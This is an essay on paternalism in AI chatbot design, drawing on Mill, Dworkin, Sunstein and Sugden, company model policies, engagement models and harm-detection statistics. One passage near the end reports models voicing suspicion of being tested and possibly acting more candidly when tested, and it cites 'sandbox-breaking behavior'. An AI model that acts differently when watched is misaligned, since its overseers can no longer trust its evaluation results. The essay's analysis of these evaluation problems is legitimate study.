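The paternalism objection goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) starts from Mill's principle that people may interfere with an adult's liberty only to protect others, never solely for the adult's own good.

Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The company can see that Ruth talks to its chatbot for two hours a night, but it can't see that calls to her sister usually end in an argument about their mother's house.

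Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two liberal arguments, one from results and one from a right of autonomy. According to the first, permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than forbidding it. Suppose 1,000 people are still talking to a chatbot after an hour. Stopping would make 200 of them better off by 5 each and the other 800 worse off by 3 each. If the company makes everyone stop, the result is:

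(200 × 5) − (800 × 3) = 1,000 − 2,400 = −1,400

A reminder that anyone can dismiss does better. If half of the 200 people act on it, the total gain is 500. Annoying all 1,000 people by 0.2 each subtracts 200, which leaves a net gain of 300. So the argument from results counts against compulsion more than against advice.

The second argument is that paternalism violates a person's right to run her own life even when it benefits her. Mill thought a person's way of living her life is best because it is her own, whether or not it is best in itself. Ruth could therefore admit that she would be happier if she rang her sister and still deny that the company has the right to make that happen.

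In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Shiffrin explains why paternalism can be insulting as well as intrusive. She describes it as substituting your own judgement or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly theirs to control, because you think yours is better. Suber also notes in *Paternalism* (1999) that paternalists suppose they can make wiser decisions than the people they act for.

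A company is badly placed to make that claim because it applies one idea of a good evening to millions of users, whereas a friend who thinks Ruth should go out more knows her and will listen to her side. Barnes's warning about dismissing people's own testimony also applies if the company treats users' approval as a symptom of the problem.

### Which measures are paternalistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives Dworkin's later analysis, in which someone acts paternalistically towards a person if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he thinks doing so will be good for her. The table applies these three conditions to some things a developer might do.

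| Measure | Interferes with liberty or autonomy? | Without consent? | Only for the user's good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to flatter | No | Usually | Seldom, since accuracy is a reason too |
| A reminder she can dismiss | Barely | Unless she asked for it | Usually |
| Locking her out after an hour | Yes | Unless she asked for it | Usually |
| Suggesting that she ring a friend | No | Usually | Usually |
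| Secretly making replies duller so that she leaves | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Withdrawing the product | Disputed | Usually | Depends on the company's reasons |

Declining to flatter Owen leaves him free to borrow the money. Mill himself thought that concern for someone's good justified reasoning with him, persuading him or even pleading with him, but not compelling him.

Flattery can come closer to paternalism than candour does. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that someone has a right to, among the clear cases of interference. One of his examples is a teacher who is less than honest about a student's lack of philosophical ability. If a company trained its assistant to praise Owen's plan to protect his feelings, Owen could accuse the company of paternalism. A company that flatters him to get better ratings isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for his good, but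 that hardly makes the flattery easier to defend.

Interference can't mean only removing options. Ruth could go on talking to the chatbot after the company secretly made it dull, but the company has tampered with how she decides. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that covers interference with a person's decision-making, including interference that is indifferent to their values.

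Shiffrin's account also counts some refusals as paternalistic even when they don't interfere with what a person does. In one of her examples, a friend refuses to help you build shelves because he thinks you rely too much on other people. He has taken nothing from you, but he has treated your character as his concern. Priya, who wanted calming down before her wedding speech, could make the same complaint about an assistant that insisted on listing the speech's faults for her own good, when it could have encouraged her without saying anything false. She would have a much weaker complaint if it merely refused to call a bad speech brilliant, because respecting her judgement doesn't require saying things that aren't true.

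Dworkin's conditions are hardest to apply to the withdrawal of a product. He considers a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear whether the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. Users similarly have no permanent claim to a product, so it is unclear whether withdrawing it interferes with theirs.

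### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A practical test of overriding user satisfaction came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn an April update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present GPT-5 as a simplification, with one system that switches between models automatically. Many users protested on Reddit and elsewhere. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth and compared the loss to losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

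Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 10 August that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. He said OpenAI wanted to treat adults as adults. But he also worried about users who feel better after each conversation while the product moves them away from their longer-term well-being, however they define it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite renewed protests. It said this was because most people had moved to newer models and it wanted to concentrate on those.

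If these explanations are true, neither withdrawal was paternalistic, because OpenAI wasn't acting only for users' good. Users could still have a fair complaint, because OpenAI had encouraged people to rely on the model and then gave them 15 days' notice. In May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

A less famous practice, switching models during sensitive conversations, fits Dworkin's conditions much better. In October 2025, OpenAI described how ChatGPT handled the sensitive parts of conversations, such as those where users showed signs of acute distress. If the user had selected a model that doesn't reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4o, the system would pass that part of the conversation to GPT-5 Instant. ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked. The switch overrode the user's explicit choice, without specific consent, for the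 user's own good.

OpenAI's unannounced model switches may still have been justified. Someone in acute distress may not be choosing freely, and a worse answer could put their life at risk. That defence doesn't cover every conversation a classifier marks as sensitive, and it doesn't explain why users should have to ask whether they have been switched. OpenAI could have announced each switch when it happened and let people switch back once the danger had passed.

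### Whether neutrality is possible

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has defended mild forms of paternalism for two decades, would say that the objection demands something impossible. With the economist Richard Thaler, he made the case for nudges, which change how people choose without forbidding options or significantly changing their costs. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers, but it has to put something there, so Sunstein concludes that wishing nudges away is pointless.

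Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks it is too hasty to conclude that steering people's choices is unavoidable. An employer can enrol staff in a pension by default, leave them out by default, or make them choose. Making them choose takes up their time and may still subtly push them, but framing doesn't sway every choice, and Koralus notes that some researchers doubt there is good evidence that nudges work at all. He also objects to stretching the word "architecture". Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling their streets urban planning wouldn't show that planning is inevitable. Choices always have some setting, but it doesn't follow that someone must design that setting to steer people.

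Sunstein's point is stronger for chatbots than for old cities, because a chatbot has no manner until a company trains it. Ruth's chatbot will be warm or curt depending on whether raters reward warmth or brevity. The company can't avoid influencing her by leaving everything to the ratings, because that is also a design choice, one that favours whatever people like in the moment.

This reply is enough to reject the demand for a product with no influence, but it doesn't justify any particular influence. Having to choose a manner for Ruth's chatbot doesn't give a company permission to wean her off it. Koralus worries more that if a few AI systems steered nearly everyone towards approved choices, people would stop learning from one another's different decisions. He would rather have systems ask questions that help users reach their own judgements.

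The reply works best when the company is undoing its own influence. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases give people a reason to keep reading that has little to do with their question. Removing them doesn't replace the user's judgement with anyone else's, even if some users enjoyed them.

### Restoring an informed choice

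Mill held that if a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and there is no time to warn him, you may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg developed this idea into a theory usually called soft paternalism. It permits interference when a choice isn't substantially voluntary, or when interfering is the only way to find out whether it is. If the man knows the bridge is damaged and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

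Owen, much like the man on the bridge, lacks information about the risk he is taking. A candid assistant would tell him that his town has too few customers and leave the decision about the loan to him. This may not count as paternalism at all, since it forces nothing on him. Farid also lacks information, and a soft paternalist could support telling him that the assistant's suggestions lean one way.

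Weak paternalists interfere only when someone's means are likely to defeat her own ends, while strong paternalists also correct the ends. In Dworkin's example, a weak paternalist may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float, but not one who jumps because he values spontaneity. Justifying a correction to Owen's customer numbers requires only weak paternalism.

Telling the contented poet the truth, by contrast, corrects his aims, since he would rather not know. Even an objective-list theorist could leave him alone. As a decent compromise, the chatbot could stop calling the poems brilliant, talk about what he was trying to do in them, and give a frank opinion whenever he asked.

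Soft paternalism offers little against Ruth's objection. If she knows what the chatbot is and how it has affected her evenings, her choice is already informed. The company might reply that nobody who understood her situation would choose as she does, but that reasoning would let soft paternalists override any choice they disagreed with, as hard paternalists do. To avoid this, a developer has to decide in advance what users need to know, tell them, and accept what they choose.

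### Better off as judged by whom?

Thaler and Sunstein offer a standard that seems to suit Ruth better. In *Nudge* (2008), they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so a nudge helps people reach ends they chose. If Ruth says she wants to see more of her sister, reminding her serves her own purpose. London and Heidari similarly think that well-meant help can become unjustified paternalism when it doesn't serve a person's own projects.

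In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden doubts that people always have a judgement to consult. In his view, Thaler and Sunstein picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, whose true preferences would appear if someone removed the faults. Suppose a man takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. He knows everything relevant about both and reasons correctly each time. We can't say which choice was the mistake, because nothing in his reasoning needs correcting.

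Ruth may call her sister or talk to the chatbot depending on which her phone shows first, and be content either way. If a company put her sister first and claimed that this was what Ruth really wanted, it would be making the choice for her and attributing it to her.

Sugden would instead give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. This seems right for many ordinary choices, but it works less well for Ruth's if she has already lost her sister's calls because of the chatbot. Sugden's criticism also doesn't help a company that flatters Owen, because his mistake about the size of his town doesn't depend on the order in which he sees his options.

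Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, finds a similar difficulty in AI advisers designed to help people live by their own values. Such an adviser might model both the user as she is and the person she wants to be, then give advice that brings her closer to the second. But her picture of that person may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and it will change over time. The adviser can hold her to the values she started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor, or follow whatever she values now, which he calls chasing the horizon. Ines's case involved the same choice between old and new preferences, but here the adviser must also distinguish a real change in values from a lapse.

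His solution is for the adviser to reason with her about it. Ruth's chatbot might say that in March she wanted to see more of her sister but has hardly mentioned her since, and ask whether she still wants to. The question gives her a chance to form an answer, even if she doesn't already have a settled one. Sugden could point out that the question is itself a nudge, since it draws her attention to her sister. But Ruth can see what the chatbot is asking and why, and she can say no.

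### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should treat people like Ruth. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the highest, called root rules, but users can override the lowest, called guidelines, without saying so explicitly. OpenAI makes as many instructions as it can guidelines, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

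Mill would agree with several passages in the October 2025 edition. The assistant may push back politely on a request that seems to be against the user's interests, but it must respect her final decision. It can suggest ways for her to approach a difficult colleague, but it must never contact him or her on its own initiative. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to pursue revenue. In its example, a user who is short of money learns that the free plan may be enough for her.

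The same edition contains a new root rule, "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI, it discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion. This is the least Millian part of the document, because Ruth can't switch off a root rule, however well informed she is. OpenAI could defend the rule as a limit on what its own product does, since Ruth remains free to rely on the assistant as much as she likes. That defence is good as long as the rule stops the assistant from encouraging her reliance. It would be weaker if the assistant kept raising the subject after she had asked it to stop.

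Two later updates mostly concerned teenagers, though the August 2026 one also clarified how assistants should treat false premises, such as Owen's customer numbers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company aims to benefit users and not to maximise revenue or time on site that doesn't benefit them. Someone still has to decide which of Ruth's hours benefit her. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) has the same ambiguity. It says models should help users "make their own best decisions", but what a person decides for herself isn't always best for her.

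Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the user's point of view. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for her unless she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic lists flattery and fostering isolation among the things people generally see as corrosive, and calls various forms of paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

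Under Anthropic's test, Ruth's reliance could be acceptable while someone else's identical reliance is not. That respects her more than a uniform rule does, but it requires the model to predict what she would think after reflecting, possibly from only a few conversations. If the prediction is wrong, the model's judgement replaces hers, even though the test is meant to follow hers. A uniform rule at least lets her know what to expect. In practice, either company's model would probably comfort her and mention her sister. These documents describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

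### Handing the decision to the user

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help her act in line with her own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else sets the goals. The easiest way to get her authorisation is through a setting. ChatGPT already lets people adjust its warmth and tone, but style made no difference to the effect of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a warmth setting doesn't give Owen control over that effect. A more useful setting would let him choose whether to hear the problems with a plan first. Many people never open the settings menu, so the company would still have to choose a sensible default or ask everyone at the start.

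Advance commitments suit people who want different things at different times. In the savings scheme Save More Tomorrow, employees agree now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Ruth could decide one morning that the chatbot should close at eight on Tuesdays, when her sister rings. The closure interferes with her evening, but she has consented to it, so it doesn't meet Dworkin's second condition.

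If the chatbot followed the Model Spec, Ruth couldn't make this commitment just by telling it. A user's later instructions replace their earlier ones, so "stay and talk" on Tuesday night would cancel what she had asked for that morning. An app developer's instructions are harder for a user to cancel. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told an AI maths tutor to give only hints, and it continues to do so when the student tells it to ignore its instructions. A companion app could store Ruth's commitment as a developer instruction and let her cancel it with a day's notice. The delay would protect her plan from a weak moment without binding her if she really changed her mind.

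Disclosure imposes less on users, but it also protects them less, as the failed warnings about biased autocomplete showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar result for a nudge meant to help. In a study of end-of-life care, a default option had just as much effect when researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults usually work. Companies therefore can't rely on disclosure to cancel a harmful influence, and they can't easily claim that a helpful one has to be kept secret.

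### When the state decides

OpenAI trusts the market to correct overprotective products, because it expects developers who restrict users too much to lose customers. That pressure protects Ruth from a chatbot that lectures her, but not from one that pleases her at the expense of her other relationships, because that chatbot will keep its customers.

A government can bind every company at once, so that none loses users by being the first to act. China has done this with rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 combined several kinds of paternalism. It required companies to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and forbade them to obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. A reminder hardly interferes with anyone, and the rule about leaving protects the user's own decision. The draft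 also required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene in extreme cases, which would require close monitoring of private conversations. And it barred services that imitate the relatives of elderly users, even when the user understood the imitation and wanted it.

Dworkin would call that last ban impure paternalism, because it restricts one group to protect another, as a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Impure paternalism can feel less insulting because nobody orders the user to do anything, but the user still loses the option. The draft also had purposes other than protecting users, since it prohibited content that endangered national security.

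A legislature has a better claim than a company to settle such questions if citizens can vote it out, but Chinese citizens can't. Even a legitimate rule may lead companies to remove a feature if that is cheaper than redesigning it. Before the Chinese rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were switching off custom human-like agents. Someone housebound like Walter would then lose his evening conversations and get no visitors in their place.

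## Which harms each view tells developers to look for

To find a more targeted remedy than removing a feature for everyone, a company has to know what its product does to people. What it should look for depends on which account of well-being is true. It also has to look for wrongs that leave nobody worse off, such as secretly steering Farid's opinion.

| | What counts as evidence | How to measure it | What complaints and ratings miss | Typical error |
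|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential account | Lives that feel worse than they would have under the baseline | Repeated mood reports over months, with a comparison group | Later low moods that users don't connect with the product | Treating a pleasant conversation as a pleasant life |
| Preference-based account | People not getting what they want, or would want if informed | Asking again once they know the facts, or comparing outcomes with aims they stated beforehand | Approval that rests on a mistake | Counting wants that the product created |
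| Objective-list account | Less knowledge, skill or friendship than under the baseline | Checks on accuracy, unaided skill and human ties | Losses that nobody minds | Mistaking the developer's tastes for the user's good |
| Wrongs without harm | Influence that people have a claim against | An audit of the methods of influence | Influence that nobody detects | Excusing the method because nobody ended up worse off |

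### Taking the measurements

On an experiential account, it matters when the company asks users how they feel. Suppose Ruth's mood is 7 out of 10 in the hour after a chat and 4 in her other 15 waking hours. Her average is about 4.2, but a survey that appears as the chat closes would record 7. Asking at random times would correct this, but it wouldn't show whether she would have been at 4 anyway. To find that out, the company also needs to survey a similar group of people who use a different design or no chatbot.

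Companies seldom train models on results like these. Anderson and colleagues describe the obstacle as a credit-assignment problem. If Ruth feels low in March, it is hard to tell which of several thousand replies contributed, whereas a rating comes right after the reply it is about. A company that only wants to know whether one design is worse than another can avoid the problem by comparing groups.

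On a preference-based account, the company could show Owen how many customers his town can supply and how often the assistant praises bad plans, then ask whether he still approves of the praise. But it would need to know those facts, and it could present them in a way that pushed him towards an answer. Asking users about their aims at the start is simpler. If Ruth says in January, before the chatbot has had a chance to change her answer, that she hopes to see her sister every week, the company can ask in June whether she does. A missed aim is a reason to ask her more but doesn't prove harm, because she might have dropped the aim for a good reason.

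An objective-list theorist would want evidence beyond the user's own opinion. Someone could compare Owen's estimate of his customers with local figures, ask Farid to argue his case without the assistant, or ask Ruth's sister how often they talk. The company would also have to decide which skills matter. Sharma and colleagues regard losing a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that definition, a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. A perfectionist could reply that navigating by the stars was a worthwhile use of the sailor's mind.

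An audit for wrongs doesn't require any users. Testers could give Farid's assistant the opening of a letter in favour of the congestion charge and a matching opening against it, then count the arguments it suggests for each side. They could also check its instructions and training rewards for methods that depend on users not knowing about them. Testers would find a slant even if no user had changed their mind, but they couldn't tell from the audit how many users had.

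### What choices and ratings reveal

Companies already have plenty of data on what users choose, such as how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what a platform can learn from such data about users whose own preferences conflict. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has nearly emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

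In the model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Her impulsive side, system 1, makes her continue automatically whenever an item appeals to it. Her forward-looking side, system 2, decides whether to open the app, and also whether to stay when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what she really wants. The results depend on four quantities:

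- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while she is still interested.
- W is what she would get from spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which they call moreishness.

On average, she wants to see 1/(1 − q) items, and system 1 then carries her through another p/(1 − p). This gives:

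Items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The table shows two changes that a company might make to its content.

| Content | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Either change lengthens her sessions by the same amount, but one makes her better off by 3 and the other worse off by 3. The company can't tell from session length alone which has happened. If it kept increasing p, she would see more and more items until p passed about 0.83, when her net benefit would become negative and she would suddenly stop opening the app.

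Longer use can also mislead a company when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos that replaces one short, simple video. A chatbot that spreads an answer over ten messages would mislead the company in the same way.

Her continued use is still evidence that the app benefits her compared with having no app, because in the model she opens it only if she expects to gain from it. But it doesn't rule out that a different design would be better for her. With the moreish content, she is 2 better off than with no app and 3 worse off than with the original.

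Even the comparison with no product can fail for an AI system. It assumes users can estimate what they gain, which Owen can't do while he believes the praise. It also assumes the product doesn't make the alternatives worse. Suppose a moreish chatbot leads Ruth's sister to stop ringing, and W falls from 1 to 0.5. Ruth's net benefit from the chatbot rises from 2 to 6 (1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3), but only because she now has less to do without it.

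Kleinberg and colleagues recommend supplementing data on users' choices with surveys. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A company could also ask people how long they meant to stay. The user with the moreish content wanted 5 items and saw 8, a gap of 3, which corresponds to a p of 0.75. Minimising this gap would be a poor goal, because it is also zero for someone who avoids the app. These surveys don't resolve Ines's case, because the chatbot changed what she wants on reflection, which the model treats as fixed.

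In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far Twitter users' choices diverge from their stated preferences. For each of 806 American users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The system ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, and Twitter had found in its own experiments that the system kept people on the site longer.

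When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the ranked tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones. The ranked political tweets scored 0.18 lower than recent political tweets, even though people spent more time with the ranking. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and happier, by 0.12, so it isn't obvious whether they count as harmful on an experiential account.

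The researchers then built a third timeline from the tweets each user said they wanted. It contained less anger and made readers happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side, and it contained about as much hostility towards that side as Twitter's ranking did. Users would have got what they asked for but heard less from people they disagreed with, which an objective-list theorist might consider a loss of knowledge. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

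A small change avoided this drawback. When a user rated several tweets equally, Milli and colleagues chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The approach is attractive for a developer worried about paternalism because it applies the outside standard only where the user has expressed no preference.

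### Why most flags would be wrong

Surveys reach only some users, so a company might also use a classifier, a model that flags potentially harmful conversations. Rare harms are difficult to detect this way. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,300 conversations, about as often as severe potential for distorted beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90 per cent of these cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other conversations.

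| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not harmful | 1,299,000 | 12,990 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | 13,890 |

Only 900 of the 13,890 flags, about 6.5 per cent, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.07 per cent of harmless conversations. Running the flagged conversations through another classifier with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to 86 per cent if the two made unrelated mistakes, but models with similar training will often misclassify the same conversations.

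The company can't rely on users to confirm the flags, because people who endorse a harmful effect will say that nothing is wrong. Suppose 800 of the 900 users with correct flags are satisfied, and 2 per cent of the 12,990 with wrong flags are unhappy for some other reason. If the company keeps only the flags that users confirm, it will have 100 real cases and about 260 false ones. The share of correct flags rises to 28 per cent, but the company has discarded eight of every nine harms it had found.

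Farid couldn't confirm a flag either, because he doesn't know that his opinion changed. Telling people the relevant facts before asking would help, but the company would have to establish those facts for nearly 14,000 people, most of whom it had flagged by mistake.

Trained reviewers could check a sample instead, but they need to know what to count as harm. A reviewer who follows an objective-list account would mark the contented poet's conversations as harmful, while one who follows an experiential account would not. So a claim that a classifier catches 90 per cent of harms is incomplete unless developers also say which account the reviewers used.

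A randomised trial can measure harms without identifying individual cases, but it has trouble detecting rare ones. Ten thousand conversations would contain only about eight harms of this kind, too few to show up in an average. Trials are better for common, mild effects such as slightly greater loneliness, and screening is better for rare, severe ones.

### What the system cards measure

AI companies publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes its standard safety evaluations, including those on user well-being, as assessing how the model handles requests. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance also assesses the model's replies. The table sorts such measures by the account that best justifies their use.

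| Measure | What it assesses | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health and self-harm | Replies to people who may be at risk | All three |
| Emotional reliance | Whether replies break rules on unhealthy attachment to the chatbot | Objective-list |
| Sycophancy | Whether agreement or praise goes beyond what the facts warrant | Objective-list, or preference-based if users want the truth |
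| Unnecessary refusals | Whether the model turns down harmless requests | Preference-based, counting actual wants |
| Political even-handedness | Whether the model treats political views fairly | Wrongs, or autonomy on an objective list |
| Covert influence campaigns | How well a model can plan and run one in a simulation | Wrongs |

These tests help find faults that matter under any view of harm. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own app. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's mental health results were about the same as Opus 5's and that it was slightly more even-handed on political prompts.

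In OpenAI's emotional reliance test, created in October 2025, another language model grades ChatGPT's replies against the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. A perfect score would mean that the tested replies broke none of those policies, but it wouldn't show how much Ruth relied on ChatGPT or whether she still spoke to her sister. The test fits an objective-list account best because a reply can fail even if the user welcomes it. OpenAI could also defend the policies by arguing that dependence makes people unhappy later.

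A policy can also be mistaken about what helps people. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that some safeguard scores had fallen for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. He wasn't worried, partly because he suspects the model is often right and the grading rules are wrong. If so, a model could get a lower score for a better reply.

Simulated conversations may also be a poor guide to real use if a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company's main alignment test covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes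 their behaviour in real use harder to predict. For example, if a model is more candid when it suspects a test, its sycophancy score will be too favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests taken from real use and reported that its responses were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Real requests are a better guide than invented ones, but this test still covers only what the model wrote.

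None of these measures tracks users after the conversation to see whether they ended up worse off than they would have been under a stated baseline. A model could improve on every row of the table while its users became lonelier. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) similarly notes that researchers know little about how chatbots affect the beliefs and mental health of their hundreds of millions of users. The companies could measure this, since OpenAI researchers worked on the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues.

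### Acting without knowing which account is true

A developer can act without settling which account is right. One cautious policy is to deal first with effects that are harmful on all three. In Fréget and colleagues' trial, for example, the loneliness counts against the conversations on an experiential account, the lower life satisfaction on a preference-based account, and the solitary dinners on an objective-list account. Owen's failed business is probably also harmful on all three.

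This policy is a sensible way to set priorities, but it is too narrow on its own. It would never help the contented poet, who is harmed on only one account, and it would exclude Farid if he didn't care where his opinions came from. Users are least likely to complain in cases like these.

Another policy is to weight each account by the developer's credence in it, meaning how likely the developer thinks it is to be true. Suppose a developer gives 40 per cent to the experiential account and 30 per cent to each of the others. Flattering the poet is worth +2 on the experiential account, +1 on the preference-based account because he would rather not know, and −6 on the objective-list account. The weighted result is:

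(0.4 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) − (0.3 × 6) = −0.7

The flattery therefore counts as harmful overall, even though the developer thinks it is probably harmless. But if the objective-list loss were −3, the result would be +0.2. The three accounts don't determine how many points of pleasure equal a point of self-knowledge, so the developer could choose a scale that gave the answer it wanted. Weighting is most useful when the result stays the same across a wide range of scales.

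A third policy is to look for every candidate harm but act on only some of them. Knox and colleagues' list of possible harms from AI companions suits this policy well, since they suggest developers use it to decide what to monitor. A developer could measure loneliness, informed approval and time with friends without first deciding which matters most.

This third policy seems best, because a duty to look for possible harms is much easier to defend than a duty to override users' choices. Counting how many users have stopped seeing friends is worthwhile even if the developer thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that friendship is good for people who don't want it. But to justify stopping Ruth from talking to her chatbot, the developer would need good reason to think that the loss is real, that it outweighs what she gains, and that the decision is the company's to make.

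The classifier's error rates also matter more when a company overrides users. If the company cut off every user whose conversation the classifier flagged, it would wrongly cut off about 14 people for each one it correctly cut off. If it only sent a sample of the flagged conversations to reviewers, the same errors would take up some staff time and reduce some users' privacy.

The company's findings can also help users decide for themselves. If it finds that people who talk to the chatbot for two hours a night tend to lose touch with relatives, it can tell Ruth, who may then ring her sister or carry on as before. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it. Owen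 could choose the coach before showing it his plan. The company could then compare how people fare with each role.

Looking for harms can also wrong people. Ruth might reasonably object if company staff read her evening talks to find out whether she was lonely. A developer can reduce this problem by recruiting volunteers for surveys and using tools that summarise patterns across many conversations without showing staff the originals, as Sharma and colleagues did. It can learn what a design usually does without monitoring everyone.

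A company might also prefer not to look for harms, because a harm is harder to excuse once the company knows about it. If it never tests Farid's assistant for a slant, it can call any slant an accident. That is a good reason to have outsiders do some of the testing. Anthropic had external evaluators test Opus 5.5 before its release, and companies could also have outsiders study what happens to users after release.
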